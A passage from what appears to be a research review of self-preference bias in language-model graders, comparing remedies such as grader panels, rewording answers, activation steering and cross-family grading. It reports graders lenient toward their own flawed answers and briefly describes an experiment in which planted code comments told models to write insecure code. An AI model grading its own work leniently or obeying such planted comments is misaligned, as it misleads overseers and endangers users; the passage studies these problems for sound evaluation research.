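The reduction on code was statistically significant for every member except Qwen, but none of the changes on IFEval were significant. Gemma's and Llama's faulty programs were probably easier to catch than the average, just as GPT-5's were harder, so their ratios of 0.41 and 0.48 don't mean that the panel was biased against them. Even a fair panel wouldn't have a ratio of exactly 1 for every writer.

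Pombal and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to accurate members, but their analysis doesn't support this. Across all 2,497 possible panels of two to six graders, they examined what predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio of the panel's own verdicts. Higher accuracy also went with a higher average ratio, not a lower one. On code, the average ratio was about 1.8 higher when the members' average accuracy was 10 points higher, probably because GPT-5 is both the most accurate grader and the one with the ratio of 20.

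There is less evidence for using panels on open-ended tasks. Pombal and colleagues used the panel's vote as the answer key on HealthBench, so they couldn't also test the panel there. In the résumé study, adding two small models to the vote reduced GPT-4o's self-preference, though part of the reduction may have come from added noise. A panel's members can also share a preference, such as for long answers, which voting won't reveal.

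### Dropping the criteria graders disagree about

Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference on IFEval fell when they removed the criteria on which the twelve graders agreed least. Measuring agreement doesn't require an answer key, so researchers could apply the same filter to essays.

A filter that removes criteria with less than 80% agreement between graders can miss self-preference. If eleven graders fail an answer and only the model that wrote it passes it, 55 of the 66 possible pairs of graders still agree, or 83%, so the filter would keep the criterion despite a clear case of self-preference. It would remove a criterion that split the graders evenly, because agreement would be only 45%. The filter therefore mostly catches criteria that most graders find confusing.

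The other weakness is specific to open-ended tasks. Graders are likely to disagree most about tone, originality and persuasiveness, so filtering an essay rubric could leave criteria that are easy to agree on but are poor measures of the essay's quality. This matters less on IFEval, because a program can still check any criterion that the filter removes.

### Hiding who wrote the answer

If a grader favours text that it recognises, rewording the text should reduce that preference. Mahbub and Feng borrowed the idea from methods for detecting machine-written text, which rely on small edits changing a text's perplexity more for the model that wrote it. They had a separate model, Llama-3.3-70B, replace two words in the grader's own answer with synonyms, choosing words that were not very common and did not appear in the question.

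This modestly reduced harmful self-preference on the QuALITY reading test. But when Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to three of the graders on the same test, two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, already graded their own wrong answers more harshly than other models' wrong answers. A further drop in those two graders' votes for their own answers may therefore mean that they now grade their own answers too harshly, not that a bias was corrected.

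A fuller disguise, in which each grader rewrote its rival's answer in its own words, made graders favor their own wrong answers more. Suppose a grader has misread a story and answered that the village chief is lying, while its rival answered that he is telling the truth. Putting both answers in the same style doesn't correct the misreading, so the grader still picks the answer that agrees with it. Hiding that agreement would require changing what the answer says. Mahbub and Feng conclude that self-preference can't be fully eliminated, because the grader would have to judge without using its own view of what is correct, and that a better aim is to keep it from relying on that view too heavily.

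Rewording should reduce self-preference more on open-ended tasks, where style has more influence on the verdict, and the AlpacaEval rewriting experiment suggests that it does. But the wording of a story or an essay is part of what the grader is supposed to judge.

With code, one can check that a rewrite hasn't changed anything important. Mahbub and Feng did this by confirming that each restyled program behaved like the original on the problem's tests. But anyone who has those tests can use them to grade the program, so there is no need to disguise it.

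### Steering the model's activations

As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to reduce self-preference by changing these numbers directly, without retraining the model. Their simpler method compares the average activations when the grader votes fairly with those when it wrongly favours itself:

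$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{fair}} - \bar{h}_{\text{biased}}.$$

Adding a small multiple of the vector $v$ to one layer during grading should push the grader towards fair verdicts. The other method starts with an arbitrary $v$ and adjusts it step by step until the grader becomes more likely to give the desired verdict and less likely to give the biased one.

The main experiments used an open-ended task. Llama-3.1-8B compared its own summaries of 1,000 news articles with GPT-3.5's, and a majority of three other models decided which summary was better. The table shows how often each remedy changed the grader's vote. A good remedy would have a high figure in the first column and low figures in the other two.

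| Remedy | Undeserved votes for itself | Deserved votes for itself | Deserved votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaging, authors named | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Step-by-step adjustment, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Step-by-step adjustment, authors named | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Further training with DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Reminder about bias in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |

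The 97% is much less impressive given the second column, because a grader that always voted for GPT-3.5 would score 100%, 100% and 0%, close to both averaging results. The vector seems mainly to make the grader vote for the other model's summary.

The effect on accuracy depends on how common each kind of vote is. Suppose that out of 100 votes, 30 are undeserved votes for itself, 40 are deserved votes for itself and 30 are deserved votes for the other model, so the grader starts with 70 right. With the authors hidden, averaging would lower this to 57 and step-by-step adjustment to 65. DPO, which corrected only half of the biased votes, would raise it to 78. That may flatter DPO, since its training covered all three kinds of example and perhaps some of the same articles. (The reminder's figures look wrong, because a grader that changes all of its deserved votes for itself and none of its undeserved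 ones must be able to tell them apart.)

Several members of this team later wrote the paper with Roytburg, which warns that remedies aimed at uncorrected self-preference may target the wrong cause. In this experiment, the team counted a vote as biased whenever the grader chose its own summary over a better one, so some of the votes that the vectors "corrected" were probably guesses.

Remedies that retrain the model need an equally broad test, which reasoning dependency generation didn't get in the original study.

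### Changing the set-up

Some remedies change the grader's input, or have something else make the decision, without changing the grader itself. The simplest is to paste the answer into a fresh conversation, so that it doesn't appear in the grader's own turn. On code, this restored the grader's ability to separate working patches from failing ones almost perfectly. Khullar and colleagues also planted comments in software that told models to write insecure code, and kept the patches in which the models had complied. In one setting, the grader was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the grader's own.

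Asking the model to grade its code in the same conversation takes less compute than starting a new one, since the model can reuse the work of reading what came before. Developers who do this need to test the grader on code it has just written. If they test it only on a fixed set of other models' programs, they may not notice that the grader has become less accurate on its own code, because it grades other models' programs almost perfectly in either format.

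It is less clear whether a fresh conversation would help with essays. In the essay test, Khullar and colleagues report that ratings shifted towards leniency more often than towards strictness when the text appeared in the model's own turn, but the results varied between models and the ratings measured harmfulness, not quality. A fresh conversation also does not affect the self-preference that appears in blind grading, on either kind of task.

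Using a grader from another family gave the largest gains on the verifiable tasks that Lu and colleagues studied. Chen, Wei and colleagues recommend choosing the model that is best at the task itself as the grader, and sending each kind of question to a different specialist. These approaches conflict when the best solver also wrote the answer. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 gave the most accurate verdicts overall (97% correct) but was by far the most lenient towards its own programs. A reasonable compromise would be to have GPT-5 grade other families' code and Claude Sonnet, whose verdicts were 95% correct, grade GPT-5's. Sonnet may also struggle with GPT-5's subtler bugs, though.

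For code, running the tests is better than any of these methods. When GPT-5 graded its own programs by reading them, it missed more than a third of the test failures. Running the programs would have caught all of them, and test results aren't affected by a grader's preference for its own style or by mistaken beliefs it also had when writing the code. Running the tests can still miss bugs they don't cover. Using a program is also better for any other criterion it can check, such as a word limit on an essay.

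### Splitting an essay criterion into parts

An open-ended criterion often contains parts that are easier to check, such as the facts in a persuasive essay. Suppose the task is to argue that a city should make its buses free, and the rubric's only criterion is "The essay makes a persuasive case." One could replace that criterion with five smaller ones.

| Checkable part | How to check it | What it leaves out |
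|---|---|---|
| States its position in the opening paragraph | Read the paragraph | Whether the opening makes anyone want to read on |
| Gives at least three reasons, each with evidence | Count them | Whether the reasons are strong and the evidence supports them |
| Every figure matches its source | Compare them | Whether these are the figures that matter |
| States an objection and replies to it | Find both | Whether a doubtful reader would raise that objection, or accept the reply |
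| Has no more than 800 words | Run a word count | Whether the essay spends its words well |

For example, an essay that gives three thin reasons and answers the objection that some people prefer cycling would score five out of five on the rubric. An essay with only two reasons would score four, even if one reason is a careful account of a similar city where free buses worked and the essay answers the obvious objection about cost. Most readers would probably find the second essay more persuasive.

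*JudgmentBench* found something similar with real experts, whose direct comparisons of legal work matched its intended quality far better than their rubric scores did.

One fix is to use a sixth criterion for what the other five miss, such as whether the essay would convince an undecided reader, and have a model from another family judge that criterion. Even if the same model has to judge all six, splitting persuasiveness into separate criteria limits the bias. Suppose a grader passes its own essays 12 percentage points more often than equally good ones when it judges persuasiveness as a whole. If it is just as biased on the sixth criterion, which carries a third of the marks, and unbiased on the other five, the advantage falls to 4 points.

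Grading the five parts separately may introduce some self-preference, however. Splitting can turn a question of taste into a question of fact, and a grader tends to repeat its own mistakes on questions of fact. For example, if the model recalled the wrong bus fare when it wrote the essay, it will probably approve that fare when it grades, unless it is given the source.

How the criteria are written and presented also matters. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found somewhat more self-preference on negative criteria, such as "is overly verbose", so "has no more than 800 words" is better because it is both positive and objective. On IFEval, graders favoured their own answers slightly more when they saw the criteria one at a time than all together, perhaps because a single failure is easier to explain away. Someone other than the grader should write the list, since students in the 1989 experiment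 by Dunning and colleagues rated themselves just as generously with criteria they had chosen as with none.

Tests of splitting a grade into separate criteria suggest that the criteria need to be narrow. In the AlpacaEval study by Yang, Hu and colleagues, having graders judge five broad qualities separately reduced self-preference, but mostly in one model. In the medical ranking study, five broad criteria made almost no difference. Average self-preference was close to zero on HealthBench, for which doctors wrote roughly ten specific criteria per conversation. These studies also used different graders and measures, so a direct test would have the same graders mark the same essays with one broad criterion, five broad ones and a dozen narrow ones.
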